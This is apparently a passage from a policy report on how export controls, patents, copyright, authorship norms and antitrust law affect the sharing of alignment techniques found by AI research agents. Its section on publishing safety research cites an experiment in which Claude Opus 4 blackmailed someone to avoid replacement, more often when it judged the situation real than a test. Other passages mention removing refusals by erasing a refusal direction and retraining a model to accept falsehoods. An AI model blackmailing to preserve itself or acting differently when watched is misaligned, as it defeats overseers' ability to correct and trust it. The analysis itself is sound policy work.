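These controls therefore don't cover the published deception method. They would cover an unpublished one but would rarely restrict it, because most ordinary software know-how can go to most countries without a licence. The main exceptions are embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and certain military uses. A January 2025 rule would have added controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, but not on methods for making models safer. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

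A university could lose the export-control exclusion for fundamental research if it accepted a sponsor's veto over publication or a supplier's ban on disclosing output. Foreign students on the project could then need a licence if the technology was controlled. OpenAI puts this risk on customers by barring them from submitting anything that needs a government licence for export.

China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable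 and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

If a Chinese laboratory's agents found an alignment technique, the timing of publication could matter more than the subject. Once the technique was public, the exemption would let anyone abroad use it. Before then, the laboratory would need permission to share it privately with a foreign laboratory if it fell under one of the 23 entries. A first open-source release might also need permission, because the draft simplifies licensing for open-source exports but still requires an application. A safety exemption for unpublished alignment techniques would remove the need for permission, but officials would have to decide which techniques qualified, and many methods that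 make a model more obedient also make it more useful.

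## What follows if the technique is published?

When Chen and colleagues published the deception method in August 2026, they gave up any trade secret in it and, in much of the world, any chance of a patent. They also stopped everyone else from patenting the same method, because a public description becomes prior art. Preventing such patents is the main legal reason for a company to publish a technique it wants to stay free to use.

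### What a public description blocks

Under US law, nobody can patent an invention that was described in a printed publication, or otherwise available to the public, before the application's filing date. The USPTO's Federal Register notice (2024) explains that an earlier disclosure defeats a claim for lack of novelty if it describes every element of that claim. The same disclosure can also help show that a different claim is obvious.

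The agent's mini-paper contains every element of three of the four hypothetical claims on the deception method. Those three claims cover consistent answers under pressure, corrections for false statements alongside acceptance of true ones, and matched pairs of the two. The USPTO should reject a rival's application for any of them now, even if the rival's own agents found the method without seeing Anthropic's study.

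The published method does not prevent the loss of instruction following, so a company that found a remedy (Claim 4) could still patent it if the remedy would not have been obvious to someone who had read the mini-paper. Every laboratory that wanted to use the improved version, including Anthropic, would then need a licence from that company.

Publication also has no effect on patents that other people applied for earlier. A laboratory that trains with the published recipe still infringes an older patent that covers the recipe. The laboratory may not be able to find out about the application, because one filed in July 2026 could stay confidential until January 2028 or later.

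If Anthropic publishes only part of a technique, whatever it has not released, such as any unpublished records of failed attempts, can remain a trade secret.

### A year's grace in the United States, none in Europe

Some countries give an inventor time to file after publishing.

| Place | Effect of the applicant's own publication | Last chance to file on the deception method |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Does not count against an application within one year | August 2027 |
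| Japan | Does not count within one year, if the applicant declares it | August 2027 |
| European Patent Office | Counts at once, apart from six-month exceptions for abuse of the applicant's trust and for certain international exhibitions | Gone |
| China | Counts at once, with a few narrow exceptions | Gone |

A company that wants both a publication and a European patent has to file a patent application before it publishes. It can file in the United States the day before, then use that filing date for a European application made within a year.

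The American exception covers a disclosure by the inventor, or by someone who got the material from the inventor. This helps the human researcher who wrote the best rival proposal on deception. Chen and colleagues published that proposal too, so the researcher, or whoever now holds the rights, has until August 2027 to file for a US patent on whatever is new in it.

The exception doesn't fit well when an employee claims to have conceived the method by reading and understanding the agent's mini-paper. The agent wrote the text before the employee saw it, so it did not come from the employee. If the USPTO cited the mini-paper, the employee would have to swear that the published work was their own. An employee who co-wrote the study could argue that they made the disclosure themselves, but the study labels that text as the agents' idea.

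Waiting out the year has also become riskier. If other people publish variations in the meantime, they count as prior art, because the exception covers only what the inventor had already made public. Anyone can now run Anthropic's released harness on the published method and post the results within days, so an applicant who files eleven months later may find that most of the natural extensions can no longer be patented.

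### Does text that no person has read count?

In its 2024 notice, the USPTO asked the public 15 questions about AI and patentability, including whether the law requires prior art to have a human author. It also asked whether AI hallucinations should affect how examiners treat a disclosure, and whether AI-written text could become so plentiful that it unfairly blocked patents.

Two existing rules prompted the questions. The first presumes that a person of ordinary skill knows all the relevant prior art, which is harder to defend when a machine wrote the text and nobody reviewed it. The second presumes that a method works if an earlier document describes it fully, unless the applicant proves otherwise. Loeb & Loeb's *Will AI-Generated Prior Art Ruin the Patent System?* (2024) predicted that much of this text would be nonsense or unworkable. The Intellectual Property Owners Association (IPO,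 2024) replied that existing law was the right framework, but that examiners needed guidance on when an AI-written disclosure is publicly accessible and how an applicant can show that it does not work.

The office later announced a public listening session in the Federal Register. It does not seem to have adopted a separate rule for AI-written text since then, and it said in the 2024 notice that it was not changing any practice, so the ordinary rules apply.

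An AI-written text probably counts as prior art under those rules. Thaler lost his American patent case because the statute defines an inventor as an "individual". The provision on prior art doesn't use that word and depends on whether the invention was available to the public. European law similarly counts anything made available to the public, even if nobody looked at it.

American courts have never required proof that somebody read a document for it to count as published, but they do require that an interested person could find it. In re Hall (1986) concerned a single doctoral thesis in a university library in Freiburg, and the court held that cataloguing it was enough. In re Cronyn (1989) held that student theses at Reed College were not accessible enough, because the only index was a set of cards filed by the students' names. The mini-paper on deception easily passes this test, since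 a public study prints it and introduces it as the agents' best method against deception. Hundreds of mini-papers in a code archive, under program-generated file names, would be more like the Reed College theses.

The presumption that a published method works is harder to justify for agents' ideas. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments on jailbreaks, three teams of agents proposed 1,188 methods but trained and scored only 453. If Anthropic published all of them, examiners would presume that the 735 untested methods also worked. A later applicant could at least test an alignment technique easily, since each method trains in about half an hour on one chip. Drug companies could not test AI-written lists of molecules as easily.

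A published method can still count towards obviousness after it is shown to fail, because under the USPTO's manual even a reference that describes something inoperative "is prior art for all that it teaches". That seems reasonable for a mini-paper that explains why its method should work. But a list of thousands of untested combinations teaches very little about which one to choose, so a court should give it little weight.

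### Copyright in papers and code that agents wrote

Stephen Thaler also brought the leading American case on AI and copyright. In 2019 he tried to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its only author and himself as the owner. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he described the work on the form as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused to register it.

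In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed with the Copyright Office. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) quotes the court's holding that the Copyright Act requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". Under that rule, an employer can still be the legal author of what its staff write, but putting a company's name on a paper creates no copyright if no person wrote it.

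The Supreme Court turned down Thaler's appeal without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That ended the case, though Morgan Lewis notes that the Court could still consider the human-author rule in another one. The ruling concerns works that a machine made entirely. Where people and agents both contributed, the Copyright Office still asks the narrower question of how much of the expression a person determined.

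Open-source licences on agents' code are weaker if the code has no copyright owner. An open-source licence is a copyright owner's permission to copy and change a program on certain conditions, and American courts have enforced those conditions through copyright since Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008). If nobody owns the copyright in the deception method's program, nobody needs permission to copy it, and the conditions bind only people who have agreed to them by contract.

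Little is lost if a permissive licence can't be enforced on agent-written code. The MIT licence, for instance, lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. A "copyleft" licence such as the GPL also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to release its source code on the same terms. A laboratory might choose one in the hope that rivals would have to share their improvements to a safety method, but rivals could ignore that requirement if an agent wrote the code. Even if people wrote the code, a company that only uses the program privately to train its models does not distribute it, so it does not have to release its source code.

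SourcePulse's directory entry *automated-w2s-research* lists the code from Anthropic's April study under the MIT licence. That licence does not cover the August code, which is in a separate repository under Chen's own account, so laboratories should check the licence file there before copying anything. Anthropic describes the harness as open source and invites others to "use it to align their own models", so it would have difficulty objecting later. The MIT licence does not mention patents, while Apache 2.0 includes an express patent licence from each contributor. Apache 2.0 is therefore the better choice for a laboratory that wants to reassure users during the one-year American grace period for filing patents.

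The clearest copyright in the deception method belongs to outsiders, because the agent's program takes its general prompts from Dolly, a collection that employees of the software company Databricks wrote and released under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may use Dolly commercially, but anyone who distributes an adapted version must offer it on the same terms. The best human proposal takes its facts from SciQ, a set of science questions whose licence forbids commercial use. A company could therefore have more trouble running the human proposal as written than the agent's method, although it could replace the SciQ facts with others.

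British law has protected computer-generated works with no human author since 1988, and it treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating the work as the author. The government has consulted on dropping this rule. While the rule applies, a licence on the agent's program may bind a laboratory in London but not one in San Francisco.

### Whose name goes on the paper?

Credit is a separate question from ownership, and it is debated most fiercely in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), OpenAI puts its company name on papers by its AI systems, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a June 2026 statement that the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves credit for people. It describes mathematical results as belonging to "specific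 authors who take credit for their discovery" and who answer for their correctness. The Next Web reports that it also asks mathematicians to disclose every AI tool they use and not to list AI systems as authors.

The main argument for human authors is responsibility. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which makes recommendations to AI companies based partly on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, starts from the norm that authors understand a paper's argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A company can take responsibility, for example by withdrawing a paper, but naming it as the author does not show that anyone there understands the proof. Listing Claude as the author is more informative about who did the work, but less useful to a reader who wants someone to take responsibility for it. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification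 on authorship* objects that OpenAI's approach also contradicts the authorship policy of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computer science.

András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to expand public knowledge and understanding, whether the results come from people, AI or both.

Three people signed Anthropic's alignment study and labelled the agent's mini-paper as an agent's work, so people take responsibility and the agents get credit. This seems better for an alignment technique than either of the companies' practices in mathematics. A laboratory that trains a model with the method needs to know whom to ask when something goes wrong, and that a person did not design the method.

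Disclosing AI use is becoming normal. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Quanta puts the share of new papers with such disclosures at about half by late November. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. His essay includes one, which lists the tasks he gave to an AI model, such as finding examples and helping with the bibliography, and states that he wrote all the text.

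An author list does not decide who invented something. In 1982, a US court accepted a scientist's explanation that his co-authors had only worked under his direction and were not co-inventors (In re Katz). Naming Claude as an author would therefore not by itself defeat a patent, but a detailed account of what Claude did could.

### Public claims about agents as evidence

A defendant in a US lawsuit can use the other side's public statements against it. Suppose Anthropic filed a US patent application on the deception method before August 2027, named an employee as the inventor, and later sued a rival. The rival would quote Anthropic's announcement, which describes Claude as working autonomously and finding the fixes itself. It would also quote the study's summary, which suggests that "current AARs may not need guidance from experienced researchers". A patent requires a person to have conceived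 the invention, and both statements would help the rival argue that no person did.

Thaler's copyright case shows how hard it can be to take back a statement that a machine worked autonomously. He told the Copyright Office that a machine had created a picture autonomously, then argued in court that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The appeals court refused to consider that argument because he had not made it to the office.

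Anthropic would have a better reply than Thaler did. In the study, "guidance" means only a researcher's idea for the agents to start from, so the finding does not settle whether an employee conceived a particular claim. Chen and colleagues also expect people to refine the agents' methods, and a refinement can have a human inventor. The mini-paper and the logs would be stronger evidence than either statement, but they also suggest that the agent conceived the technique.

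Playing down the agents' role to protect a patent would mislead other researchers about how the method came about and risk a charge of deceiving the patent office. A laboratory that wants a patent can publish an itemised disclosure like Kretschmer's, as long as a person supplied the idea the patent claims.

### Publishing more than anyone can read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). People or other AI systems have to check the remaining papers, roughly 400, by reading them.

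Five days earlier, arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and computer science, had limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the cap a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

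Publication on a company's own site can be prior art, just as a preprint can, so limits on journals and servers will not stop agents from adding to the prior art. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in its own public code repository. Under arXiv's cap of two papers a month, one submitter would need 30 years to post them there. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* links directly to two of the manuscripts, which are on versions of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about turning a needle in a small space.

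Alignment researchers could face the same flood. Anthropic's agents wrote up 1,601 methods. At 15 minutes per mini-paper, a person would need about 400 hours to read them all, which would cost $60,000 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Retraining every model would take at most about 800 hours on one chip, or $2,400 at $3 an hour, plus the cost of scoring. Agents could do most of that work with the released harness.

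Rerunning a method establishes less than a computer-checked proof does, because it shows only that the method achieves its score on particular benchmarks. People still have to decide whether those benchmarks measure the right thing, which requires reading at least the methods they plan to use.

A laboratory that wants to keep a family of techniques free from patents could publish every mini-paper its agents write, at almost no cost. To be useful as prior art and as research, the collection would need a subject index, a score for each tested method and a label on each untested one. The scores also matter for safety, because without them readers could not tell which methods make a model worse.

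## Which outcome would let other laboratories use the technique?

Any laboratory has been able to train its models with the deception method since August 2026, because Anthropic published it and did not claim a patent. Otherwise, other laboratories might have learned of it much later, paid to use it, or never heard of it.

### Five outcomes for the deception method

Suppose the agents had found the method on 1 August 2026. For outcomes that depend on a patent, suppose also that a person had conceived the method and that Anthropic had applied for the patent the same day.

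| Outcome | Who learns the method, and when | Who may use it | Cost to another laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced patent | Everyone, from about February 2028, unless Anthropic publishes sooner | Licensees until 2046, then everyone | A royalty, or the cost of finding a substitute |
| Patent under a pledge | Everyone, probably in August 2026 | Anyone who keeps to the pledge's conditions | No fee, but a risk of losing protection in a dispute |
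| Trade secret | Anthropic's staff and anyone it confides in; others only by finding it themselves | Anyone who finds it independently | About $1,000 for each small search, which may miss it |
| Contract limits on a rented agent | Whoever the customer tells, if the contract lets it tell anyone | Every reader, but perhaps not the customer on a competing model | Nothing for readers; the customer may need the supplier's permission |
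| Open publication | Everyone, in August 2026 | Everyone, subject to other people's patents | Adapting and testing the method |

Under an enforced patent, the usual 18-month wait before an application becomes public could matter as much as the price. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, told Congress in 2026 that foreign models trailed American ones by four to six months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. On that estimate, comparable foreign models would be in use for a year or more before their makers could learn from the application how to reduce deception. Anthropic could publish sooner, since its filing date would already protect it, but it would not have to.

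A laboratory that used the method between the application's publication and the grant would not infringe, but it might owe a reasonable royalty for that period if it had actual notice of the application and the granted claims were substantially the same as the published ones. After the grant, a university in the United States that retrained Gemma to see whether the method worked could infringe, because Madey v. Duke University (2002) left researchers with almost no exemption for experiments.

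A company that pledges not to enforce a patent has little reason to hide the method, so it would probably publish on the day it filed the patent application. Other laboratories could start using the method at once, though with some legal uncertainty about the pledge's conditions. A large company can ask its lawyers to judge that risk, but a small one may avoid the method altogether.

Trade secrecy leaves other laboratories freer than an enforced patent would, because they may use the method if their own agents find it. However, only laboratories that search for the method will find it, and a company that doesn't care whether its chatbot gives in to pressure won't pay to do so, even though its models probably need the method most.

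Big Innovation Centre's *When AI Innovation Moves Beyond Intellectual Property* sorts AI innovation into three paths: patents lead to disclosure and diffusion, trade secrets to control and concentration, and open models to access and growth. This fits expensive assets, such as datasets and computing clusters, better than it fits alignment techniques. Another laboratory may find a secret technique with a two-day search, and an enforced patent would disclose the deception method to everyone but bar most of them from using it.

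If a customer had found the method with a rented agent, it could usually publish the method, except under terms like Google's for some preview models. Readers could then use the method more freely than the customer, which might not be allowed to use it on a chatbot that competed with the supplier's.

Open publication removes the legal cost, but a laboratory would still have to adapt the recipe to its own model and test it. Training Gemma with the recipe costs only about $1.50 in chip time. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers commonly use to build agents. They also cite a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can entrench bad tendencies a model already has. The deception method is a form of consistency training, so a laboratory that copied it without checking might fix one failure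 and entrench another.

### How earlier safety methods spread

The history of RLHF, which trains models on human preferences, suggests that publication is enough for a technique to spread widely, although not always quickly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described its modern form in 2017, but it remained largely a research method for almost five years. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT followed that November, and by July 2023 Meta had released Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model trained with the same general method.

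OpenAI had not patented the basic method, so patents did not cause the long wait. RLHF needed large language models worth training and a great many human judgments. Chen and colleagues note that Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. A small laboratory in 2023 was free to copy the method but could not easily pay for data on that scale.

Constitutional training needed far fewer human judgments and spread faster. Anthropic described it in December 2022. Nine months later, Google researchers reported that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for training a model to summarise text. In early 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published code for applying the method to an open model.

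These two methods are the favourable cases. They became well known because their makers published them, and this history would miss any method that a company kept to itself. There is some evidence that companies withhold research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that July that most of OpenAI's safety work went unpublished and that the company should release more. Neither account shows that a company hid a working alignment technique to keep an advantage, but outsiders would struggle to find out if one had.

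By 2026 the remaining practical barriers were much lower, at least for failures that a test can score. The training set that worked best on the early Claude Opus 4.8 had about 2,400 examples. The alignment stages of Llama 2-Chat and Tülu 3, an open model, each used 100 to 1,000 times as much data, including roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3. The comparison favors the agents, because the trial covered only ten failures while the older pipelines also taught general helpfulness. Even so, a laboratory that reads about a method today often has the resources to try it.

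Agents also turn published research into new methods quickly. In work on jailbreaks, Anthropic's agents combined ordinary safety training with a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. A company that withholds a method now also keeps it out of the literature surveys that every other laboratory's agents would read.

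### Should companies publish their safety methods?

The case for openness is that an unsafe AI system can harm people who aren't its maker's customers. For example, a rival's AI agent might lie to its operators while running a power station or a bank's payments. A company that keeps a working safety method to itself therefore leaves everyone at some risk, including its own staff and users. It also gains much less from competitors' products being worse than a firm in most industries would, because those products could cause a disaster or provoke governments into restricting the whole industry.

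Publication helps laboratories that are willing to use a safety method but unable to find one. One objection is that careless companies would not use the method even if it were free. The deception method made Gemma worse at following instructions, so a company competing on helpfulness might decline it whatever the law allowed. This is a good reason not to rely on publication alone, but it does not favour secrecy.

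Openness also lets outsiders look for hidden errors in the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that such errors can leave a developer wrongly confident that its model is safe, even if the agents are not sabotaging the work. Outsiders may miss the same errors, especially if they check the work with similar agents, but they bring different models and tests and have less reason to want the method to succeed. Researchers outside Anthropic's study published the warning about consistency training, and a laboratory working in secret would have had to discover the problem itself.

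Withholding a method makes more sense when it also raises capability. RLHF began as a way to make AI systems do what people want, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Critics argue that publishing it therefore sped up the race that alignment researchers were worried about. It is hard to say how much, since companies had strong commercial reasons to find something similar. Secrecy would have limited the gain in capability to the company that held the secret.

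People can also use a published method to make models less safe. The refusal finding that Anthropic's agents used to strengthen models also lets people remove refusals from open-weight models, by erasing the direction that controls them. Someone could swap the targets in the deception method and train a model to accept false statements. This adds little danger, because teaching a model to say false things was never difficult. The decision to publish should depend on how much a description adds to what a malicious reader could already do. A method for resisting pressure adds little, but a reliable way to extract a model's knowledge of weapons could add a great deal.

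*When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that publishing this research will teach future models to look aligned during tests. Developers train models on text from the public internet, including papers that explain how researchers catch misbehaving models. The essay calls this material an "adversarial training manual." As evidence, it cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The model did so in 6.5% of cases when it concluded that it was in a test and 55.1% when it concluded that the situation was real.

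That experiment shows that a model behaves very differently when it believes it is being tested, but not that the belief came from published safety research. A capable model might work it out from an unrealistic scenario. Leakage is a more certain problem for test questions, since a model that has seen the answers will score well without being safer. Developers can filter known tests out of their training data only if they look for them, and discussions of a test are harder to filter than the test itself.

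The best compromise is to publish methods and hold back some tests. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed something similar for biological risks. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes three tiers: information that companies should publish, information they should share only with trusted experts, and information they should keep private. Chen and colleagues named their hidden benchmarks in the published study, so agents that search the web in a later run could identify them. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore choose new hidden benchmarks and share them only with evaluators.

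### Licensing on safety conditions

A patent holder could license a technique only to companies that accept safety conditions. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, did this with its patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Its 2016 licence to the seed company Monsanto forbade gene drives, which spread a trait through a wild population, and seeds that grow into sterile plants. The holder of a patent on the deception method could require licensees to let outsiders audit their models for dishonesty and to publish the scores.

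The idea has a flaw when the patent covers a safety method. If a company refuses the audit, the holder's only sanction is to deny it the method, which leaves its models more deceptive than they need be. Denying a seed company a gene drive, by contrast, makes the world safer. Conditions would work better for a technique that companies also want for commercial reasons, as they wanted RLHF, but the holder would still face the usual problems of getting and enforcing the patent. A holder that wants the deception method used widely would do better to attach no conditions.

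### Private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also share safety information without publishing it. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies fund. Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed an agreement in March 2025 to voluntarily share information about risks from the most capable AI models.

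The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement focuses on risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum had already arranged for researchers at other firms to get notice of vulnerabilities that Anthropic was publishing.

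The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows recipients to use shared information to improve safeguards, evaluations and monitoring, to do safety research, and to guide "safety-specific" model development, which includes generating data to train away a known safety gap. They may not use it to improve their models in other ways.

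The agreement probably would not cover sharing the deception method. A member could report that a model stops telling the truth when a user offers a tip, because that is a weakness. But the remedy is a training recipe, which is not a vulnerability, threat or dangerous capability. The agreement's list of permitted uses would let a recipient train with it, but the agreement may give the discoverer no clear basis for sending it. Members may share more in practice than the categories suggest. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, includes "enhanced safety protocols" among the things that members have exchanged.

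The Forum reports that the exchanges have led to concrete improvements at its member firms, but it does not describe any in enough detail for outsiders to judge. Membership is a clearer limit, since according to Just Security neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any start-up belongs. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Universities and makers of small open models would still have to wait for a technique to be published.

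### What competition law allows

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits agreements between rivals. US courts condemn price-fixing and similar agreements outright, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Anthropic's publication of the deception method raised no competition-law issue, because the company acted alone and left every rival free to use the result. Sharing the method privately with one competitor would probably be lawful too, because it would give that competitor another way to improve its product. The legal risk grows if the companies also agree on when to release models, commit to using the same method, or use the exchange to shut others out.

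A coordinated pause in development carries more antitrust risk than any other form of cooperation, as an article in Lawfare argues, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less. Public debate has focused on pauses, which makes sharing techniques look legally riskier than it is.

Company lawyers are nevertheless cautious. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They were working on a replacement in mid-2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports. A company can ask for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months. Meserole said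 antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that OpenAI had by then been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Hetzscholdt (2026) writes in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* that on 18 September a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. As the suit illustrates, agency guidance can't settle the matter alone because it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

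A bill in the U.S. Senate would let other laboratories use the technique. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about listed AI risks. "Assistance" includes software and data, so it could cover a training program. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce such a risk, and a recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses. The exemption would not protect exchanges of price information or agreements to divide a market.

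The bill would only partly cover the deception method. One risk it lists is AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee or control it, including through deceptive activity. A frontier model that misled its evaluators could meet that description, but a small chatbot that named the wrong capital to please a user would not. The requirement of an exclusive purpose is a bigger obstacle. A company that used a shared method to make its chatbot more reliable for customers would be improving a product, and it could lose the exemption unless that purpose was insubstantial. The protection would therefore be weakest for safety techniques that are also good for business, which companies have the most reason to adopt.

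Supporters and opponents mostly argue about the bill's other half, which would let companies agree to delay or limit AI development after notifying the Justice Department. The Just Security article, written by people who advised the sponsors, argues that the burden of proof and the government's power to seek a court order would prevent abuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

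Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey by the business lobby, opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted guidance from the agencies. One cited National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), in which engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves on the ground that cheap work endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. The case is a serious obstacle to a pause but matters much less to sharing a technique, because sharing doesn't suppress competition.

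For alignment techniques, guidance seems the better remedy. The agencies could state that they won't challenge companies for exchanging safety training methods and test results, as long as the companies exchange no prices or release plans and remain free to use other methods. The agencies did something similar for cybersecurity information in 2014. Companies remained nervous, so Congress added a statutory exemption the following year. It could do the same here without deciding whether to permit pauses.

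Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could recommend techniques like the deception method to the whole industry. It could also write standards that only its founders can afford to meet. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a fire safety code, and the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to them. Open membership and public standards would reduce that danger and help the techniques spread.

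### Proposals to widen access

Reformers could try to change each outcome that keeps a technique from other laboratories, but most available tools apply to patents, which are not the main obstacle.

With **broader pledges**, the leading laboratories could jointly promise never to enforce a patent on training or testing a model for safety. They hold few such patents, so they would give up little and the promise would change little. It would not bind the banks, universities and software companies that have filed patent applications on variations of RLHF, and it would not reveal any secrets or relax the terms of any supplier's contract. Free permission also does not guarantee use. Volvo let other car makers use its patent on the three-point seat belt, which one of its engineers designed in the late 1950s, but front shoulder belts became standard in American cars only after federal rules required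 them from 1968.

**Patent pools** let several owners license their patents together. In 1917 the US government pushed aircraft makers into a pool because the Wright and Curtiss companies' patents were holding up war production. Since 2005 the Open Invention Network has offered free cross-licences on patents related to Linux. A pool would help if different companies held patents on the deception method and on the low-rank adaptation it uses.

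A patent pool for alignment techniques would need a different design from most commercial pools. Regulators accept pools of patents that a user needs together, but are suspicious of pools that combine substitutes, because the owners would otherwise compete on price. Agents produce many substitutes, so the safest pool would charge no royalties and admit any laboratory, even one without patents. Like a pledge, it would not remove restrictions based on trade secrets or contracts.

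**Compulsory licences** would let a laboratory use a patented technique without the owner's consent, in return for a fee. Since 1970 the US Clean Air Act has allowed courts to order such licences for patents that a company needs to meet certain pollution limits, if it has no reasonable alternative. A similar rule for AI safety would give laboratories access even if the owner refused to pledge not to enforce the patent. But the rule would need a mandatory safety standard, which US federal law does not yet impose on AI models. Most requests would also fail because substitutes would be available. The rule would not cover trade secrets, and it might encourage more of them, since a company has less reason to apply for a patent if it expects to lose control of it.

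**A legal duty to disclose safety methods** is the only proposal here that directly addresses secrecy inside companies. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice goes this far. A workable duty would apply to methods that a developer used on a model it had released, and would give it a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to describe them. Nobody would have to publish or read all 1,601 mini-papers, because the duty would cover only methods that a company trusted enough to use. Developers could disclose dangerous methods to regulators in confidence.

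Under such a duty, companies would argue about whether a method was for safety or capability, and those that disclosed a trade secret might demand compensation under the Monsanto ruling. A company might also invest less in methods that it had to give away, though this is less of a worry for methods that agents can find cheaply. The duty would not stop a patent holder from suing laboratories that used a disclosed method, so lawmakers would have to pair the duty with a pledge or a compulsory licence.

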